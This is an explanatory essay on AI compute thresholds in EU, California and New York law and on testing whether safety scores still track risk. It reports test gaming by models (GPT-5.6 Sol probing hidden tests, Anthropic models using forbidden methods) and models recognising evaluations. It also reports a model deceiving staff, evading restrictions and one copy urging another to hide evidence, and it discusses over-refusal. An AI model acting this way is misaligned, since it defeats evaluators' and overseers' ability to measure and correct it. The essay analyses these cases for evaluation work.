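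Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission's AI Office can also classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk.

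California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that defined frontier models by compute, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024). Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". A year after the veto, he signed a bill that included a compute limit.

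The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short report when it releases a model. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

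New York's RAISE Act at first covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The state then adopted California's definition and revenue test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

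| Rule | Limit (operations) | Main duties above the limit | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security, share test results | The president, who revoked the order in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report; large companies also publish and follow a framework | The legislature |
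| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | The legislature |

None of these rules forbids a developer to train a model merely because it is above the limit.

### How a fixed number drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, through better data, model designs and training methods. A fixed limit therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. How fast that level rises depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The following table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

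| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency improves 3x a year | If it improves 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Training an equally capable model would take less compute than the European limit after about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster rate.

After three years, the two assumptions lead to answers that differ by a factor of eight. Properly testing which is closer would require training models with old and new methods, at several sizes, while changing one thing at a time. Erben and colleagues call such experiments prohibitively expensive for researchers and suggest that regulators fund a few. Even a good estimate might not apply to the ability a regulator fears most, because compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance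 on any one of them.

Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $26 million after three years. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model for just under $1 million.

The leading developers have not responded by making their training runs smaller. Their compute has grown four- or fivefold a year, so more and more models exceed any fixed limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European limit by the end of 2028. A fixed limit therefore gets worse over time, because it covers models that are no longer near the frontier and misses efficient models that are as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers when they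 set it.

Whether the limit should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch every model with a certain level of capability, the limit should fall as efficiency improves, from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years at the slower rate. A limit meant to catch the leading models should instead rise with their compute. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the limit would reach about 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, more than 1,700 times the lower figure.

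Erben and colleagues favour the second aim. They would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise raising the European limit to 10^26 because the present one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Choosing models by rank fits the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It fits California's SB 53 less well, because that law defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out, although society may have built better defences by then. The California Legislature seems to have understood this, since it wrote in its findings that the law is meant to track the frontier without burdening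 smaller companies, and that models from behind the frontier may one day require further legislation.

### Which operations to count

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected material, usually added about 1 percent to that compute, and developers did it so often that counting every version would have been burdensome. California and New York count fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning. The EU Act's explanatory text also includes the compute developers use to generate artificial training data.

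The legislators' choice has held up better. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* found that the compute used to train models to reason had grown about tenfold every three to five months. Even at the slower of those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of the size of pretraining would overtake it in about seven months. That growth must slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's chips, but by then it is too large to ignore.

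Even with these operations counted, the total isn't a good guide to capability. An operation spent on reasoning training may improve a model far more than one spent on pretraining, so Epoch AI warns that the simple sum could become a steadily worse proxy. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With such improvements, the model planned at 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European limit, might perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations without them.

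Limits on training compute don't count the computation a model uses when it answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps. It adds that larger initial training runs also continue to help, so training compute is still relevant. But ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Perplexity would reflect efficient pretraining better than compute does, but it also misses gains made after pretraining.

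Developers can game the definition. Erben and colleagues warn that any choice a regulator makes about what to count creates an incentive to design models that comply on paper. For example, a developer could train a very large model, never release it, and use its output to train a smaller one. Whether the large model's operations count towards the small one's total depends on the wording. The EU text mentions synthetic data. California's definition does not, though a court might read its reference to "other material modifications" broadly enough to cover it.

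### Is a crude filter good enough?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the developer Cohere, correctly argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk, though Cohere has an obvious interest in lighter rules. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies short of chips already have strong reasons to get more out of less compute, and that they often publish their methods for anyone to copy.

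Heim and Koessler reply that a compute limit should only be a first filter, used to select the few models that deserve a closer look and leave other developers alone. They argue that the cruder the metric, the less burdensome and final the duties attached to it should be. A regulator may use compute to decide when to ask for a notification and an evaluation, but should use the evaluation's results to decide what safeguards a model needs. If a regulator demands some safeguards immediately as a precaution, the developer should be able to drop them when they prove unnecessary. Other regulators use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

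This is a good answer to Cohere. If a harmless model exceeds the limit, its developer only has the inconvenience of writing some reports and running some tests. But the critics are right that the same number shouldn't decide whether a company can release a model or must stop training, and the defenders mostly agree. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute limits should not directly settle high-stakes decisions. A developer also cannot offer low compute as evidence that its model is safe.

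The filter defence is much weaker for models that the filter misses. A closer evaluation can clear a harmless model above the limit, but nobody is obliged to evaluate a dangerous one below it. The argument from efficiency is strongest for these missed models. The EU has a partial remedy, because the AI Office can classify a model that is below the limit if someone there notices it. SB 53 only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models.

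Supporters also value compute limits for sparing small developers. Transformer calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. At $70 million a run, a limit of 10^26 exempts most university laboratories and start-ups. But it will exempt fewer as chips get cheaper, and lowering the limit to keep up with efficiency would bring in many more. California and New York therefore also use a revenue test, which directly protects small companies from the heavier duties. However, this means a small company with a dangerous model escapes those duties even when it exceeds the compute limit.

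### Who can change the number

A company's executives can rewrite a limit in its safety policy whenever they agree to, and they lose money when the limit delays a product. An executive order is almost as easy to undo, because a new president can revoke it without anyone else's agreement. Changing the number in SB 53 would require a majority in both chambers of the legislature to pass a new bill and the governor to sign it. A developer that wanted the change would have to make its case to legislators and the governor, largely in public, and its rivals would benefit too.

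SB 53 also makes it somewhat harder for companies to quietly abandon their own limits. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may still weaken its framework if it does so openly, but breaking the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

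A legislature's slowness keeps bad numbers in place as well as good ones. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year that, among other things, updated the definition of a covered model. SB 53 requires less. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions annually and recommend updates, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that these recommendations go to the legislature, which is free to ignore them. In New York, the office that administers the law will publish annual reports from 2028, which may also recommend changes.

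On paper, the EU can update its limit more easily, since Article 51(3) lets the Commission do so as technology develops, without a new act of parliament. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Later that year the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the timetable for the rules on the largest general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

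The power to change the number is therefore not enough. Erben and colleagues want a twice-yearly review of how many models the limit covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much efficiency has risen. With fixed review dates, the Commission would at least have to defend 10^25 or replace it. The reviewers would also need to know whether the limit is meant to identify the leading models or models with a particular level of capability, because evidence of rising efficiency can justify lowering the limit for one purpose but not the other.

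Another of their suggestions is to replace the fixed number with a formula, such as one-tenth of the compute in the largest known training run. That would avoid an argument over each update, but it would give one company a lot of influence over the rest. If a developer trained a model with twenty times the compute of its nearest rival, the limit would jump to twice the rival's total, and the law would cover only that one model. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the limit to the general trend among leading models instead, which no single training run could move so far.

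## Testing whether a score still tracks the risk

A regulator reviewing a limit, as Erben and colleagues want the European Commission to do twice a year, has to find out whether the number still indicates the same level of risk as when lawmakers chose it. Developers have the same problem with their test scores. Seven checks can help, though a metric may pass all of them and still be a poor guide to the risk.

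### Saturation

Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* how MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020, became saturated. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4 reached 86.4, but since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88 and 93, a range so narrow that the differences may be noise. Scores stopped short of 100 because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a test can stop distinguishing between models well before any of them gets a perfect score.

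Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The rate was 54.5 percent among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent among those less than two years old, so choosing a newer benchmark only partly avoids the problem.

Some tests give less precise scores as they saturate. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human programmer would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but METR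 pays the programmers it times at least $50 an hour, so timing one on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

Saturation is most serious when a developer uses a test to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic used two sets of research tasks to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.5 crossed the limits on most tasks in one set and scored 0.604 on the other, where the limit was 0.6. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of 18 staff, none of whom thought the model could fully automate the job. For Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a similar survey of 16 staff.

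METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but finds the evidence from the staff survey inadequate. On the most important question, the lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant. METR thinks this could have biased the results towards low risk.

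When a model scores at or near the maximum on a test of dangerous capability, the developer can no longer use that test as evidence of safety and needs other evidence. The model may still lack the dangerous capability. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that its research tasks are short pieces of a junior researcher's work, and that a model can do them all and still fail at a project lasting months.

### Faulty and leaked questions

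SWE-bench Verified is a capability test, and a high score means only that a model is good at repairing software. For each of its 500 problems, the model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and must write a repair, which the grader accepts if it passes hidden software tests.

Developers have used SWE-bench in safety assessments. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) names it as one of several evaluations for the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties the company's safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic took the 45 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour and treated a pass rate above 50 percent as an early checkpoint for autonomy. It listed no other test for that checkpoint, although it used others for the more serious threshold above it. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45, two short of the checkpoint.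 Anthropic also listed the subset among its safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI had already repaired this benchmark once. In 2024 it asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, threw out 68.3 percent of them, mostly because the instructions were unclear or the grading unfair, and chose the benchmark's 500 problems from the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material flaws in at least 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features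 that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3, a good model, kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the other 362. If some hidden tests there accept bad repairs, OpenAI would not find them by checking only the problems that o3 failed.

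Unlike unfair tests, leaked answers raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced the required change. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the original fixes or exact details of some problems.

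Both faults can make a safety limit give its warning at the wrong time. OpenAI did not say how many of the flawed problems were among Anthropic's 45, but suppose 20 were, and all 20 rejected correct repairs. A model without leaked answers would then have had to solve 23 of the other 25 to exceed the limit, so the warning would have come very late. Enough leaked answers would have made it come too early. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which error is larger.

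OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another coding test, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, less than five months after making it.

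Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, but the top model's score of 80.3 percent means it passed about 587. It must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lax, or because it guessed what they required or had seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

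OpenAI says that such flaws can lead to misrepresented safety cases, because these scores inform its decisions about deployment and safety. An audit is therefore worth its considerable cost. But it only establishes whether the questions are fair, and a fair test of bug-fixing might still be a poor indicator of whether a model could do dangerous work unsupervised.

### Gaming by the model

A model can also raise its own score by cheating on a test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

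| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The figures differ so much because METR works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that rate reaches 50 percent. For example, a model might make ten attempts at 16-hour tasks and succeed in five by cheating, with two successes and three failures in the five attempts where it doesn't cheat. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would probably be below 16 hours under the first two treatments and well above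 it under the third.

Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Its upper bound, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though skill at finding holes in a test is also relevant to risk. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

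METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the lower "High" level. These conclusions may well be right, but the time horizon did little to support them.

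METR's independence had limits too. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

Anthropic had similar trouble with a task in which models had to speed up code without using certain methods. After repeated automated prompts asking whether they could do more, the models often used the forbidden methods, and the grader failed to reject those solutions. The scores reflected both skill and a tendency to break instructions, so Anthropic stopped treating those versions of the task as reliable.

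Evaluators can correct only for the cheating they detect. METR believes that the rate of cheating depends on the wording of the task and the prompts around it, as well as on the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. It can do either without breaking any rule, so a search for cheating won't catch it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

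Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when a task seems real by giving it pairs of tasks, one obviously artificial and one made to look like real work. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of the artificial tasks and 6 percent of the realistic ones. If real use resembles the realistic tasks, a developer that publishes the 1 percent figure understates the rate of misbehaviour sixfold. Equal rates would be only weak evidence that the model behaves the same way in real use, because it may have recognised both versions as tests.

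A model's written reasoning can give evaluators a clue that it recognises a test. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR observed substantial situational awareness, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR also credits OpenAI with not training the model to produce more acceptable reasoning. Such training would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions, and evaluators would lose one of their few sources of such clues.

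METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to evade detection. A developer could therefore publish a better score and leave outsiders unsure whether its model had become safer or better at hiding bad behaviour. METR says a normal evaluation before release can't settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

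### Correlation with general capability

Safety scores can rise simply because models have become more capable. An honesty test with difficult factual questions will favour a model that knows more facts, even if it is no more inclined to tell the truth.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety test scores follow general capability. They combined many models' scores on a range of capability tests into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which weights the tests so that the combined score captures as much of the variation among the models as possible. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Many of the safety tests correlated highly with both capability and training compute. The title is their name for passing off gains in capability as gains in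 safety. Their correlations are for models of that time, but anyone can repeat the calculation with newer ones.

A developer could use the same idea to check its own claims. Suppose its past models gained about two points on a safety test for every point on a capability index, and its new model has gained three points in capability and eight in safety. Capability alone would predict six of the eight points, leaving two that may come from the new safety training. If the test's margin of error is three points, those two may just be measurement error.

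A safety test that correlates highly with capability adds little to what evaluators already knew from the capability score. It can still have value, because greater capability may make a model safer in some ways, for instance by helping it understand what a user wants. A low correlation is even weaker evidence about a test's worth, since random numbers don't correlate with capability either.

Capability can also make a model more dangerous. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 81 percent cover only known risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79 percent rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels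 of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Most of these tests could therefore give the same score to a model that tells one offensive joke and a model that gives out one recipe for a nerve agent.

### A misleading denominator

The choice of denominator can also make a poor record look excellent. A social network might have 10,000 hateful posts in a month and remove 1,000 of them, 900 of which its software found before any user complained. The company could truthfully announce that its software finds 90 percent of the hate speech it removes, even though it removes only 10 percent of the hate speech on its site. If it stopped acting on users' complaints, the first figure would rise to 100 percent and the second would fall to 9 percent.

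The second figure is much closer to what users care about, but it is harder to obtain because someone has to estimate how many hateful posts the company missed. To test a score, one can ask which cases its denominator leaves out.

For a refusal rate, the denominator is a list of test prompts, which may look nothing like the requests that people send. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for this:

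estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind

They tried the formula on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using each topic's share of queries in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8 percent of the test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate. In WildChat, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 involved hate. The formula gives about 1.1 failures per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 6.9 for hate. The estimated exposure is about six times as high for hate, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

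This adjustment assumes that people word their requests roughly as the test does, but someone determined to get past a refusal will word them differently. It also doesn't account for how bad each failure is, and one harmful answer to a person in crisis may well be worse than six hateful jokes. The result is still a rate, so if a developer halves its failures per query while its traffic grows tenfold, the score improves even though the number of failures rises fivefold.

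### Comparing the score with the goal itself

The most direct check is to measure the goal by a better, more expensive method and see how the result changes as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did this for language models, using reward models, which are programs that score answers. The scores from a large "gold" reward model served as the true measure. The experimenters trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate those scores. They then optimised a language model to score well with a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

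With enough optimisation, the proxy score went on rising while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. For the method that keeps the best of *n* answers, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

gain in gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimisation has shifted the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at *d* = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. A developer that saw only the proxy score would have no sign that it had passed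 the peak.

Rare but very large errors can cause the same decline, as in the thick-tailed case from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Suppose grading software marks answers out of 100 and is always right, except that one answer in a thousand contains a string of characters that triggers full marks regardless of quality. True quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10.

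| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 66 | 65 |
| 100 | 77 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

Picking the answer the grader scores highest gives better results as the number of answers grows to about a hundred. Beyond that, the top-scored answer is increasingly likely to be one the grader has overrated, and with 10,000 answers it is no better than one picked at random. Checking the grader by hand on 300 answers would probably miss the problem, because about three in four samples of that size contain no faulty scores.

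These experiments do not show where the peak lies for a real safety metric. The gold model was only a stand-in for human judgement, and developers have no gold model for harm in the world. Their closest substitute is the record of incidents that occur when people use their systems. If incidents become more frequent or more serious for a given amount of use while the safety score holds steady or improves, the score has probably stopped tracking the risk.

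METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR says it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

The record of GPT-5.6 Sol's use by OpenAI staff counted against the model. OpenAI's monitoring had found the model trying to deceive people and get around restrictions, and one copy trying to get another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR had concentrated on testing capability, so it learned of these incidents only because OpenAI shared them. An outsider who saw only the published time horizon would not have known about them.

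If a developer examines *n* independent sessions and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 3,000 clean sessions, the rate could be one in 1,000, which would mean a thousand failures a day for a service with a million daily sessions. Monitors also miss some failures, which raises this limit further. For the worst risks, developers can't wait for this evidence, because the first incident might be the catastrophe they adopted the metric to prevent.

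## Replacing or keeping scores for harmful and dishonest answers

When a check shows that a score is misleading, whoever controls the score still has to act on the result, and may have other reasons to change the score or keep it. Developers have used four main kinds of score for harmful or dishonest answers: toxicity scores, refusal rates, OpenAI's pass rates for disallowed content, and the rate at which xAI's models lie under pressure.

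### Toxicity scores

Around 2020, an obvious danger of language models was that they might continue an innocent sentence with slurs or threats. Researchers measured this by giving a model sentence openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, letting it write the rest, and scoring the results with Perspective, a program that estimates how toxic readers would find a text. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had developed Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team to improve online discussions. The program could score thousands of passages in the time a person takes to read a few, so its score was a convenient target for anyone who wanted to show that a model had improved.

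In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind tried several ways of making a model less toxic and had both people and software judge the output. Even basic methods improved the automatic scores. But after the strongest treatments, human raters often disagreed when the software still scored a passage as highly toxic. The treated models also became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects.

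A calculation shows how the raters and the software can disagree. Suppose a model writes 10,000 passages, and the software flags 90 percent of the toxic ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic passages | 1,000 | 50 |
| Toxic passages flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 180 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 18% |

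After treatment, most of the remaining flags are false alarms. To lower the score much further, the developer has to stop the model from writing harmless passages that the software misjudges.

Those passages are a skewed sample. According to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), the toxic label in toxicity classifiers' training data often correlates with African American English and with mere mentions of minority identities. Detoxification methods that rely on this data therefore steer a model away from both. In the paper's experiments, detoxification made models worse at continuing text in African American English. A speaker of that dialect might have to write differently to get good results. The toxicity score doesn't measure this harm, and may even improve when a model stops mentioning minorities.

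Jigsaw kept Perspective running for five years after these studies. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its mission has moved on. Jigsaw doesn't mention bias or disagreement with human raters in the announcement. These may have influenced the decision, but there is no evidence that they did.

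Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool, though it notes that several exist. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research on language and society and for evaluating language models. After the closure, a researcher who wants to know in 2027 whether a new model is less toxic than one from 2023 will have to score both models' output with the same new tool, because two classifiers can give the same passage different scores. This will be impossible if only the old model's published score survives.

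### Refusal rates

Chatbots raised a different worry, that people could ask them for help with crimes. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), developers most commonly responded by training models to refuse unsafe requests. A plain refusal contains no dangerous instructions and is easy for a grader to recognise, so a higher refusal rate seemed to indicate a safer model.

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusing harmful ones. Testers can detect this by adding harmless requests, including some that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If a developer publishes the refusal rates for both kinds of request, readers can see when improving one has made the other worse.

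SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publishes both a compliance rate for harmful requests and a refusal rate for harmless ones, using an internal set of hacking tasks. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of harmful or borderline requests, against 35.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI wrote the test and ran it on its rivals' models, so the ranking deserves some caution. The harmless tasks provide very little information, because four of the five models refused none of them and the fifth refused 1.1 percent. Measuring needless refusal would take harder cases, such as legitimate security work that looks like an attack.

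Refusals can also distort a capability score. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, with a note that the model had refused the task. A month later, SpaceXAI listed the same model at 78.1 percent, using a result obtained without safeguards. A reader who missed the note in July would have thought a very capable model was harmless.

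A model that refuses most harmful requests in chat may not do so in other uses. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the reasoning version of the model answered 7 percent of harmful requests in chat and failed to refuse 14 percent of the tasks in AgentHarm, a test in which people ask a model to carry out crimes such as fraud. Five months later, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the chat figure was zero but the AgentHarm figure had risen to 30 percent. The scores can also be wrong. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier refusal scores covered only English prompts, although the test set contained six languages. It corrected the error and warned readers not to compare the new results with the old ones.

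Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't measure the content of the answers a model gives. A student, a farmer or a poisoner might ask how a pesticide attacks the nervous system. A model trained to refuse has to guess which of them is asking, and then gives either a full answer or none.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes another approach. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safe alternative. Asked about a pesticide, such a model could explain how it works and what to do after exposure but leave out anything that would help a poisoner.

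A score that ignores severity can rank the more harmful of two models as safer. Suppose one model gives complete instructions for making a poison in 5 of 100 risky conversations, and another reveals a minor detail in 8 of 100. The first model has the higher pass rate, 95% to 92%. But if complete instructions are ten times as harmful as a minor detail, the first model does more than six times as much harm.

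OpenAI reports that its method made models safer on dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), reduced the severity of the remaining failures, and made answers substantially more helpful. OpenAI itself ran controlled experiments and compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with the older o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the training caused the improvement, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

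Others have adopted only part of the idea. xAI says it applies similar techniques in certain domains while still training its models to refuse and publishing refusal rates. *ALTSTEER* proposes keeping the same threshold for refusing but making the refusals more constructive.

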